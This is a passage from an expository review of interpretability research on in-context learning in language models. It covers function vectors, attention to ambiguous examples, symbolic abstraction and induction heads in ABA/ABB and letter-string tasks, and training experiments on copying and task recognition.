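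A vector can also have a high cosine with the original and still lack the part that affects the answer, so the researchers added the reconstructed vectors to prompts without examples, as Todd and colleagues had done with function vectors. They tried a range of layers and strengths and kept the best accuracy for each vector. The reconstructions recovered most of the effect of the real function vectors. In a smaller check with 20 examples, which covered two tasks and two Gemma models, they recovered between 82% and 112% of it, so a reconstruction sometimes worked slightly better than the original. The sum describes how the function vector forms, but not how later layers use it to find an answer, and that step may be far from linear.

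### Examples that fit two tasks

In ordinary prompts, an example's weight depends largely on its position. If the examples can't exchange information, function-vector heads usually attend more to the later ones. With ten examples, letting them exchange information makes attention more even. Researchers test whether an example's content also matters by including some examples that fit more than one task.

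Some English verbs have the same form in the present and the past, so the pair "put → put" could be an example of either forming the past tense or copying. Bakalova and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B ten examples, seven of which were ambiguous in this way. The intact model formed the past tense correctly 95% of the time. When it had to process each example separately, accuracy dropped to 56%, and most of the errors were copies of the query. Adding links between neighbouring examples raised accuracy only to 68%. To reach 90%, the team had to add several more routes, including some through the separators, which had hardly mattered in ordinary prompts. A set of routes that suffices for easy prompts may therefore fail on harder prompts for the same task.

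Replacing what the last position received from the ambiguous examples hardly changed accuracy, even when the replacements came from prompts that contained only ambiguous verbs. The links therefore probably don't help by making "put → put" represent the past tense. But when the researchers replaced the clear examples' keys and values with ones from prompts in which every verb was clear, accuracy fell from 90% to 46%. These replacements also came from past-tense examples, so it evidently matters that the model processes the clear examples alongside ambiguous ones.

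Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the attention weights. In one test, three of the ten past-tense examples were clear, so they would have received 30% of the function-vector heads' attention to the examples if it had been divided evenly. They received 32% without links and 61% with links. Keys from a prompt with only clear examples might not attract this extra attention, which would explain the drop to 46%.

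Bakalova and colleagues had replaced keys and values together, so they couldn't tell whether the links change where the heads attend or what information they copy. Wang and colleagues separated these effects in a two-by-two experiment. They ran each prompt with and without links between its components. They then combined queries and keys from one run with values from the other, and measured how well the resulting function vector worked in prompts without examples. The accuracies in this table are invented.

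| | Values without links | Values with links |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys without links | 40% | 45% |
| Queries and keys with links | 70% | 80% |

Links raise accuracy by 40 points in total. To divide this gain, the researchers average the effect of each change over both settings of the other. Write F(a, b) for the accuracy, where a is 1 if the queries and keys come from the run with links and 0 if not, and b does the same for the values. Then

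effect of queries and keys = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]
effect of values = ½[F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(1,0)]

Here the first effect is the average of 30 and 35, or 32.5 points, and the second is the average of 5 and 10, or 7.5 points. The two effects always add up to the total gain.

The experiment covered 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and arrangement. Queries and keys contributed at least 5 points in 146 of them. Values contributed that much in 56, and in all but three of those, queries and keys did too. So when examples conflict, links between them help mainly by directing attention to the clear ones. In 48 of the 90 combinations with ordinary tasks, neither contribution reached 5 points, which suggests that the links often add little to the function vector in these tasks. They may still help in ways this measure doesn't capture, such as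 by changing how the model represents the query.

Giving ambiguous examples less weight also makes sense in principle, because in Bayesian terms an example that fits two tasks equally well does not change the odds between them. Wang and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified transformer with one layer, one head and two possible tasks. If the best solution beats chance, it gives ambiguous examples less attention than clear ones. The proof does not show that training will find this solution.

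### An ambiguous prompt through both stages

Capitalised names create the same ambiguity for string tasks. In the following prompt, three of the five examples fit both copying and capitalising:

Jupiter → Jupiter
indigo → Indigo
London → London
velvet → Velvet
Monday → Monday
copper →

During contextualisation, attention heads at each output collect information about its input. At "Indigo", this information shows that a lowercase word has been capitalised. At the second "Jupiter", the output is identical to the input, so the pair is consistent with both copying and capitalising. Links between the outputs also carry the information that every output so far begins with a capital letter. By the fourth example, the model has processed one pair that rules out copying and two that don't.

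Function-vector heads at the last arrow combine the five examples during aggregation. Wang and colleagues published average weights for Gemma-2 2B on prompts of this kind, where the second and fourth examples are the clear ones.

| Example | Rules it fits | Weight without links | Weight with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter → Jupiter | copy, capitalise | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| indigo → Indigo | capitalise | 0.30 | 0.51 |
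| London → London | copy, capitalise | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| velvet → Velvet | capitalise | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Monday → Monday | copy, capitalise | 0.22 | −0.09 |

With links, the combined weight of the two clear examples rises from 0.61 to about 1, while the combined weight of the other three falls from 0.54 to 0.09. The function vector is then close to one built from "indigo" and "velvet" alone, and later layers should turn "copper" into "Copper". If the copying signal from the names were strong enough, the model would answer "copper" instead. "Jupiter" keeps some weight, perhaps because the model processes the first example before the others and can't yet represent it as less informative.

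The query may also help to select the right examples. In most ambiguous tasks, which examples the heads favoured depended mainly on the other examples, and changing only the query word usually just reduced the heads' attention to the examples as a whole. Capitalising was the exception, because changing the query word disturbed the preference for clear examples more than changing the examples did. The heads may be using the fact that a query such as "copper" is lowercase, like "indigo" and "velvet" but unlike "Jupiter".

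### Retrieval by similarity in text classification

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) gives similarity to the query a much larger role in its account of text classification. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each followed by "Label:" and then "positive" or "negative". The model first collects the meaning of each review at the colon. Attention heads then copy this information to the label, so the vector at "positive" represents both the label and the review. At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to the labels whose reviews resemble the new one and copy those labels.

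The researchers studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights on six classification datasets. Much of their evidence is correlational, such as the finding that the vectors at the colons resembled a separate model's representations of the same texts. They also cut connections in Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.6% with four examples. Cutting the connections from the labels to the last position lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while cutting an equal number of random connections made almost no difference. But removing the examples lowered accuracy by 17.9 points, so some information from the examples must reach the answer by other routes, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Cutting the connections from the example texts to their colons lowered accuracy by 30.6 points. This is worse than having no examples, so the cut must have done more than remove the information they provide.

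Gao and Gao provide stronger causal evidence for such a lookup. In prompts with six labelled sentences, they replaced one sentence with another from the opposite class and left its label unchanged. This lowered the right label's margin over the other label by 2.87. Transferring only the changed keys at the label positions lowered it by 2.35. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. When they swapped the labels instead, the effect passed mainly through the values. So the keys represent the class of the preceding sentence, the values represent the label, and the heads match the query by its class rather than its particular content.

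For relational and simple string tasks, Bakalova and colleagues found no sign that answers depend on such matching. They replaced the keys or queries used in aggregation with ones from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. The heads might still attend more to countries that resemble Peru, but if every example carries the same task information, shifting attention between them wouldn't affect the answer. The replacement prompts also contained the same kinds of words, so the test can't rule out matching on a general property, such as being lowercase.

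A model can often classify a review by copying the label of a similar example, but it can't find a country's capital by copying the capital of a similar country. Outputs also repeat across examples in classification but usually not in relational tasks. Gao and Gao found that the attention heads that copy labels attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and copy nothing useful, unless some label has occurred at least twice. The model retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per label, compared with 96% with six.

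No capital occurs twice in the Peru prompt, so these heads would probably contribute little there, and the same model could use function-vector heads instead. Gao and Gao tested only sentence labelling, so this remains a conjecture for capitals. The effect of repetition also varies between models. When four examples each had a different label, Qwen3-4B answered with one of these labels in 10% of prompts, and Llama-3.2-3B in 67%.

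## Rules over arbitrary symbols

A model can complete the Peru prompt from a link stored in its weights, but no stored link gives the answer when the tokens are meaningless and any token can fill any position. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest" and ends with "ks ixe". The next token should be "ks", because the third item in each line repeats the first. Researchers call this pattern ABA. In the ABB pattern, the third item repeats the second, as in "ilege iac iac". In 1999, psychologists used such patterns to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

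In a related task, the letter-string analogy, "a b c" becomes "a b d", so "i j k" should become "i j l". The example in the prompt shows the rule, which is to move the last letter one step along the alphabet, while the alphabet's order is stored in the model's weights. Researchers can shuffle the alphabet and print the new order in the prompt, so that the stored order no longer helps.

### Letter strings and permuted alphabets

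Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 57 students with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. In a basic problem, "a b c d" became "a b c e", and the task was to change "i j k l" in the same way. Other problems asked for a sequence to be sorted, extended or rid of a repeated letter. The team made the problems harder with what they call generalisations, where the second string might have doubled letters, run backwards or use numbers instead of letters. They describe the test as zero-shot because the prompt held no other solved problems, although the first pair of strings works as one example.

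GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. On problems that students solve half the time, GPT-3 would therefore be right 64% of the time. Most of the advantage came from problems without generalisations. With each added generalisation, GPT-3's odds fell by 49% and the students' by 34%. The same kinds of problem tended to be hard for both (correlation 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an abstract notion of a successor, which it could also apply to word series such as "cold cool warm".

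The ordinary alphabet is so common in training text that a model might solve many of these problems by repeating familiar sequences. To test this, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, told GPT-3 to use a fictional alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. They also widened the step from one letter to two. A problem of this kind might look like this:

x y l k → x y l b
t n j r → ?

The answer is "t n j a", because *a* comes two places after *r* in the new order. Both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on such problems. If GPT-3 had been reasoning by analogy, it should have handled the change, as a person can by consulting the list.

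In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants on analogies using alphabets with 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters shuffled. They also checked whether the models understood each new alphabet by asking for the letter before or after a given one. The models usually got this right, yet they solved fewer analogies with the shuffled alphabets than with the standard one. Misreading the new order therefore can't fully explain the drop, and Lewis and Mitchell question how robust the models' analogical reasoning is.

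Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' errors come from difficulty with counting rather than with analogy. When GPT-4 wrote and ran code to find the positions of letters in the shuffled alphabet, it solved the problems about as well as people. Without code it did significantly worse, in line with the critics' results.

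The experiment with code is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the rule, since a model that merely recited training text probably couldn't have written code for the right operation. But counting along the list is part of applying the rule, and GPT-4 needed a tool to do it, while people didn't. The comprehension check isn't conclusive either, because finding one neighbouring letter is easier than finding several letters and moving two places. The critics are therefore right that performance depended on a familiar alphabet, but the failures don't show that the models lacked the abstract rule.

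*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) also compares models with people on analogies. The circuit researchers discussed below cite it among the studies where models rivalled human performance.

The models in the permuted-alphabet dispute date from 2022 and 2023, so their failures don't show what current systems can do. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives more recent scores for two small open models, but with the ordinary alphabet. It tested them on 500 problems per rule and counted an answer as correct only if all three letters were right.

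| Rule | Gemma 2-2B, two examples | Gemma 2-2B, ten examples | Llama 3.1-8B, two examples | Llama 3.1-8B, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter one step forward | 89.0% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| First letter one step back | 17.6% | 76.4% | 64.4% | 100% |

Even with a familiar alphabet, stepping backwards is much harder for the smaller model. With two examples, Gemma got the changed letter right in only 24% of these problems, but it always got the unchanged last letter right. It evidently could produce most of the answer's form but failed at the one step that requires the order of the alphabet.

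### One ABA prompt in three stages

ABA and ABB prompts avoid the alphabet altogether, because the answer is one of two tokens in the query. This makes them better suited to tracing how a model represents a rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied them mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which answered 95% correctly after two examples. Their prompts had carets between the items:

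iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^

An ordinary induction head can't complete this prompt. The current token is a caret, and the tokens that followed earlier carets are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", but never the right answer, "ks". The researchers propose that three kinds of attention head solve the problem in sequence.

| Kind of head | Layers | Position | Result in this prompt |
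|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third item of each example | "iac" and "ptest" are marked as A |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | Last caret | The next item should be A |
| Retrieval | Late | Last caret | A is "ks" in this line |

At the second "iac", a symbol abstraction head compares the token with earlier ones and attends to the first "iac". It mainly copies the earlier token's position within its example, whereas an ordinary copying head would copy the token's identity. Its output therefore means roughly "same as the first item", which is the variable A. The head does the same at the second "ptest", and because its output describes a position, it is similar in both lines even though the tokens differ.

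At the last caret, a symbolic induction head attends to the third items of the two examples, because the missing token will be the third item of its own line. It reads A from both and predicts that A comes next, without yet specifying a token. A retrieval head then uses this prediction to attend to "ks" rather than "ixe", which raises the score of "ks".

The last step works only if the model has already marked "ks" as A and "ixe" as B. Yang and colleagues assume that it does so by adding a label to the vector at each token, which is how earlier research found that models track which attribute belongs to which person. They didn't test this assumption directly.

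### Swapping the rule while keeping the tokens

To find attention heads that carry variables, the researchers swapped the first two items in every line of a prompt. This gave them pairs of prompts that have different rules but share the relevant tokens.

| Rule | First example | Second example | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

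The third items are the same in both prompts, and so is the answer. Suppose the researchers copy a head's output at "iac" and "ptest" from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output holds only the identity of the token, nothing should change. If it holds the variable, the model should now look for B in "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". With z for a token's score before softmax, they measured the effect as

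s = [z(ixe) − z(ks)] with the copied output − [z(ixe) − z(ks)] without it

The score was clearly positive for some early heads at the third items and for some middle-layer heads at the last caret. These match the proposed locations of the symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads, respectively. To find retrieval heads, the team kept the ABA rule and reversed only the query, which changes the answer from "ks" to "ixe" without changing the variable. This time the effect appeared at the last caret in later layers.

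The heads also attended to the expected tokens, more sharply in the second example than in the first. The team then tested what the heads' outputs represent by comparing them across many prompts. If an output represents a variable, two prompts with the same variable should produce similar outputs even when their tokens differ. For symbolic induction heads, the outputs had a correlation of 0.69 with this prediction and 0.03 with a prediction based on tokens. The corresponding correlations were 0.11 and 0.35 for retrieval heads, and 0.56 and 0.24 for symbol abstraction heads, whose outputs therefore still hold some information about the tokens. Even so, a classifier trained on the outputs of either symbol abstraction heads or symbolic induction heads could tell ABA from ABB with new tokens more than 98% of the time.

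Yang and colleagues then removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get a similar effect. Some damage was expected, since they had chosen the high-scoring heads for their influence on this task, but the contrast is large. It also rules out that other heads can easily compensate for the removed ones, which was a concern in the experiments on induction heads.

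Symbolic induction heads are mostly the already known function-vector heads. Across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86 with function-vector scores and 0.11 with the usual induction-head scores. Most of the 5,120 heads score near zero on both the symbolic induction and function-vector measures, so a few high-scoring heads may account for much of the 0.86. When the team measured function-vector scores at the third item of each example instead of the last position, the correlation was 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads and 0.06 for symbolic induction heads. So symbol abstraction heads seem to extract the rule from each example, and function-vector heads seem to combine the results at the end. Bakalova and colleagues found a similar division of work in Gemma-2 2B on capitals and past tenses.

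### Other models and other solutions

The team repeated the search in 12 more models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA prompts and none for ABB. Size is unlikely to explain the contrast, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and the smallest Gemma about 2 billion. The amount of training data or some difference in design is a more likely explanation.

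Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in letter-string and verbal analogies. They again paired verbal prompts that share an answer. For example, "idle" completes both "impoverished : poor, courageous : brave, lazy :" as a synonym and "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :" as an antonym. Individual heads were less consistent across tasks than the stages. The heads that mattered for ABA and ABB patterns tended to matter for letter strings too, but the correlations in head importance were low and sometimes negative for verbal analogies. The tasks may share an order of operations that different heads carry out for different relations.

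A network can also solve ABA and ABB prompts without this circuit. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with the smallest GPT-2's architecture only on such patterns. These networks developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. Their later layers gradually changed the vector at the last position, depending on the rule, until the part that determines the output contained the correct one of the query's two tokens. This finding doesn't undermine the three-stage account of the larger models.

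Accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses a variable either, because a model can answer correctly by another method even when the tokens are arbitrary. Li and Webb trained some models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, and these solved new prompts with at least 95% accuracy. They then tried to switch the rule by adding the average difference between ABA and ABB activations at the third item. These models gave the other rule's answer only 5% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for models with vocabularies of 500 tokens or more. This is a reason to rely on Yang and colleagues' interventions more than on the 95% accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B.

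### From one example to ten

Llama 3.1 70B is already accurate with two examples, which makes it a poor choice for studying how examples help. In a 2026 workshop paper, Wessel used models that are less accurate when given few examples. With one example, Gemma 2-2B completed 17% of ABA prompts correctly, Qwen 3-4B completed 27%, and Llama 3.1-8B completed 60%. Gemma's accuracy rose to 93% with four examples and 99% with ten.

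The models did better on ABB. With one example, Gemma scored 57%, Llama 67% and Qwen 55%. Literal induction may explain part of the difference. In an ABB prompt, the right answer has already followed a caret in the query, so heads that copy what came after earlier occurrences of the current token would tend to copy it. In an ABA prompt, the same heads would tend to copy the wrong item.

Wessel scored every head as Yang and colleagues had done, using prompts with 1, 2, 4 and 10 examples. If the models switched strategy as they saw more examples, the top-scoring heads should change. In Gemma, three symbol abstraction heads, four symbolic induction heads and three retrieval heads ranked in the top five of their type every time. Two unrelated top fives would share about 0.1 heads by chance. The Llama model's rankings were just as stable. In Qwen, only one symbol abstraction head, one symbolic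 induction head and three retrieval heads stayed in the top five, but five, four and seven, respectively, stayed in the top ten.

The table shows how the score, averaged over the two rules, changed for the symbolic induction head that ranked first in each model with ten examples.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
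| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |

Wessel concludes that examples amplify an existing circuit. The Gemma and Llama scores fit this well. In Gemma, the leading head's effect on ABB prompts alone grew eightfold. But in Qwen, the leading head had less effect with ten examples than with one, although accuracy rose. Wessel suggests that the effect spreads over more heads. That may be true, but it is a different process from the same heads growing stronger.

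These scores are also limited because Wessel calculated them only from pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. Gemma gets 17% of ABA prompts right, so its ABA scores describe only the minority of cases where the circuit may have worked.

### Moving activations between prompts

In the next experiment, which covers all prompts, Wessel ran the model on a prompt with ten examples, recorded the outputs of the relevant heads, and inserted them into a run on a prompt with one example or none. The short prompt had the same query as the long one and, if it had an example, it was the long prompt's last. The table gives accuracy on ABA prompts in percent. In the column "Induction, new tokens", the ten-example prompt instead followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the short one.

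| Model and examples | Unchanged | Abstraction | Induction | Induction, new tokens | Retrieval | All three | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, none | 1 | – | 31 | 23 | 18 | 56 | 1 |
| Gemma 2-2B, one | 17 | 20 | 71 | 54 | 67 | 88 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, none | 3 | – | 36 | 39 | 48 | 72 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, one | 60 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 85 | 95 | 67 |
| Qwen 3-4B, none | 0 | – | 7 | 1 | 16 | 44 | 0 |
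| Qwen 3-4B, one | 27 | 57 | 83 | 56 | 86 | 96 | 30 |

Without examples, the symbol abstraction heads have no third item to mark, so "all three" means only the symbolic induction and retrieval heads. These are 16 of Gemma's 208 heads, and inserting their outputs raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. With one example, inserting the outputs of all three kinds raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

Retrieval heads carry the answer token, and the long prompt had the same query, so part of this gain may come from their outputs simply supplying the answer. Wessel argues against this because retrieval heads alone reached only 67% with one example and 18% with none. Those results show that the heads don't account for the whole gain, but with one example they produced about 70% of it in Gemma and 86% in Qwen.

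The column with new tokens avoids this problem, because a prompt with other tokens can't supply the answer. With one example, Llama gained as much from these outputs as from the matching ones, while Gemma kept about two thirds of the gain and Qwen about half. Symbolic induction heads therefore carry information about the rule that doesn't depend on the tokens, though in Gemma and Qwen they also seem to carry something specific to the tokens.

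The models also differ in the early stage. Inserting the outputs of symbol abstraction heads raised accuracy by 30 points in Qwen and 22 in Llama, but by only 3 in Gemma. These outputs represent an example that was the same in both prompts, so in Qwen and Llama the nine examples before it must have improved how the heads represented it. Gemma gained much more from the middle stage, so the early stage may not be what limits its accuracy.

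### A function vector in place of examples

For the last test, Wessel built one function vector for each rule by averaging the outputs of 29 heads in Gemma over ten-example prompts. Wessel then added each vector to prompts without examples and disabled some of the heads. The percentages show how often the model followed the rule.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
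| Function vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 1% |

This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the later part of the circuit works before the model has seen any example. A prompt without examples looks the same under both rules, so a vector that only made the model repeat one of the two tokens couldn't score more than 50% on average. The two vectors average 87%, so they must convey which item to repeat. They can't contain the answers, because they are averages over prompts with other tokens. The score drops sharply without the retrieval heads, which shows that the model gets the answers through those heads. Disabling the symbolic induction heads does much less damage, as expected if the vector replaces what they normally supply.

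However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25. At its natural size it raised accuracy on ABA prompts only to 2%, and at ten times that size to 55%. An ordinary prompt doesn't produce a signal of this kind at the last position, so the experiment shows more about what the later layers can do with the rule than about how they normally receive it. Wessel also ran this test only on Gemma.

Examples don't change a model's weights, so in one sense the circuit exists before the examples in any few-shot task. The claim is informative here because largely the same heads work with one example as with ten, and the last stage can operate with none. The evidence for this is good for Gemma and Llama. Qwen fits less well because its score falls, and symbolic induction outputs from new tokens don't raise its accuracy on ABA prompts without examples.

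Wessel names two further limits. The method finds only components that respond differently to ABA and ABB, so it misses any that serve both rules. This may be why Gemma reached 88% with inserted outputs, compared with 99% with ten real examples. The task is also simple, since the model only has to choose which of two tokens to copy. One would expect examples to strengthen an existing signal in such a task, but a rule such as "move two places along this new alphabet" might require more.

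Letter-string tasks require a little more than copying, and Wessel found a similar pattern in Gemma on them. The leading symbolic induction head and the leading retrieval head were the same as for ABA and ABB, but the symbol abstraction heads differed. With more examples, the scores of the two leading heads grew by factors of 5.1 and 1.6, respectively. However, Wessel didn't move activations between prompts in this task, and only four pairs of two-example prompts were usable for the rule that changes the first letter.

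## Training experiments and theories of in-context learning

Interventions on a trained model can show which attention heads it uses, but not what it had to learn earlier in training. A model might learn few-shot tasks only because it first learned to copy, and later stop depending on its copying heads. Removing those heads after training would then have little effect on performance, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the heads had never mattered. To test whether copying was necessary, they have to train the model again while preventing it from learning to copy. In training experiments, researchers choose the data, architecture and model size, so they can change one and hold the others fixed. Because training is expensive, they mostly use small models, many of which are never trained on natural language.

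### Training with less copying and with more

Some heads change from induction heads to function-vector heads during ordinary training, so few-shot learning might require an induction stage. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested this by training two models with a billion weights each, one in the ordinary way and one with most of the incentive to copy removed. The second model's training ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of neighbouring tokens already present in the text. For example, if "Harry Potter" had appeared once, predicting "Potter" after the next "Harry" did not count towards the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

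After 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences and the altered model 13.3%. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the altered model copied poorly because of which tokens were ignored, not how many. At the end of training, the researchers tested the first two models with five examples on 34 tasks that don't require copying an answer from the prompt. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. In some of these tasks, the examples happen to include the right answer. When the researchers left out such examples, the ordinary model's score fell to 15.1%, while the altered model's rose to 22.1%.

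On these stricter prompts, both models began to improve at about the same point in training, so it seems unlikely that few-shot learning can begin only after the sudden growth of induction heads that Olsson and colleagues observed. However, the altered model kept some ability to copy, with a final accuracy on random repeats 66% below the ordinary model's. Both models also did poorly on some tasks, averaging 4.3% and 6.1% on word translation, so the result concerns the early stages of few-shot learning. The main comparison used one training run per method, although a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

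Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage copying instead. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with short artificial sequences. Each sequence had 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens again. One mixture repeated them in the original order, another in reverse order, and a third used both kinds equally. At the start of training, half of the natural texts had an artificial sequence before them, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation, so the artificial sequences displaced some natural text.

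At the two smaller sizes, the mixed data produced induction heads two or three layers earlier. At a billion parameters, however, the model trained only on natural text had the earliest and strongest peaks, and it had 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with at most 6 in the others. The paper's general claim that the artificial sequences reliably increase induction activity therefore doesn't fit its largest models.

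More induction activity didn't improve few-shot performance at any model size. On 14 standard benchmarks, the models scored almost the same (24.2% for the largest natural-text model and 24.3% for the best mixture, for example). On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, such as capitalising words and choosing an item from a list, the mixtures made little difference at the smaller sizes, but natural text was clearly best at a billion parameters. The natural-text models also predicted ordinary text better at every size, so the others may have done worse simply because they were trained on less of it.

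Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores from each layer. They describe these as the top 2%, but no layer had more than 24 heads, so in practice this meant one head per layer. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks, compared with removing the same number of random heads.

| Training data | 0.13B, induction | 0.13B, random | 0.5B, induction | 0.5B, random | 1B, induction | 1B, random |
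|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% | +17.0% | −14.6% | −4.2% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copies | −4.9% | +7.3% | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed copies | −5.3% | +5.3% | −8.3% | −1.2% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −19.2% | 0.0% | −12.5% | 0.0% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 12 models. Sabry and Belz also conclude, on weaker evidence, that natural text makes a model depend most on these heads, while artificial copies create redundant ones. Removing random heads raised the accuracy of the smallest natural-text model by 17%, which suggests the results are noisy. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads also changes the order at 0.5 billion parameters, where the model trained with forward copies loses 14.1 points and the natural-text model loses 10.4. Sabry and Belz also did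 not exclude function-vector heads from the heads they removed, and Yin and Steinhardt found that these account for most of the damage in such tests.

Even the reversed sequences produced almost no heads that copy backwards. The highest score for such heads was about 0.04, whereas induction scores came close to 1 at the two smaller sizes. This may partly explain why reversal is so hard for language models, although these sequences reversed whole tokens, not the letters inside them.

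### Networks without attention

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, compared MLP-only networks with transformers trained using the same amount of computation. In the regression task, each example in a prompt pairs a list x of eight numbers with an output y = w · x plus some noise. The weights w are new in every prompt, so the network has to infer them from the examples to predict y for the query. With enough computation, both kinds of network came close to the lowest possible error. But the MLPs got worse as prompts grew longer and failed completely beyond 26 examples. In a classification task, they performed about as well as transformers at every prompt length.

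On three tasks adapted from psychology, the MLPs did better than the transformers. In one task, the network is given five points evenly spaced on a circle and must pick the one nearest to a sixth. In the other two, it must pick the odd one out of six points, which lies outside a cluster or off a line. The MLPs needed much less computation on the circle and cluster tasks, and slightly less on the line task. They also did better when the circle was larger or smaller than in training. But neither kind of network could solve the task with points in random order after training only on points in clockwise order.

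These results refute the general claim that a network needs attention to learn from examples in its input, but they don't show that a language model could do without it. Tong and Pehlevan's MLP receives the whole prompt at once and can compare any two points in its first layer. An MLP inside a language model can't, because it works on one position at a time. The tasks are also relational only in a geometric sense. Their input contains everything the network needs, whereas the Peru prompt requires a fact stored in the model's weights. Tong and Pehlevan leave open how MLPs and transformers compare on language at scale.

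### Recognising a process or counting what follows

Training can lead to different mechanisms for the same task, even within one architecture. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves among a fixed set of states (ten in this study), and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The researchers generated K chains at random and drew every training sequence from them. The network had to predict each next state, and its input didn't identify which chain had produced the sequence.

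Suppose the current state is 3. The network can predict each possible next state in proportion to how often it followed 3 earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. Alternatively, it can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. This second method needs less evidence but fails on new chains.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to recognise the chains they were trained on. With more chains, they abruptly developed an induction head and could also predict new ones. But with up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the networks lost this ability if training went on long enough, and switched to recognising known chains.

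The lower threshold seems to depend on which mechanism forms first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the previous-token attention that induction needs, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain, which made memorising faster, the threshold rose about tenfold. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different mechanisms. So a mechanism in a trained model may not be the only one, or the best one, that could have solved the task.

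The recognition mechanism has three steps. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the last MLP, ψ, combines the average with the current state:

φ = average of λ(s_{i−1}, s_i) over the sequence
prediction = ψ(s_n, φ)

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector. When they replaced it with the φ from another chain's sequence, the network predicted the next state using the other chain's probabilities. Function vectors have a similar effect in language models. The three steps also roughly resemble how Gemma-2 2B processes each example, gathers the results at the last position and applies the task in later layers, although Markov sequences have no separate examples or query. Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has yet found the full circuit behind such task representations in a large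 language model.

### Inference over known tasks

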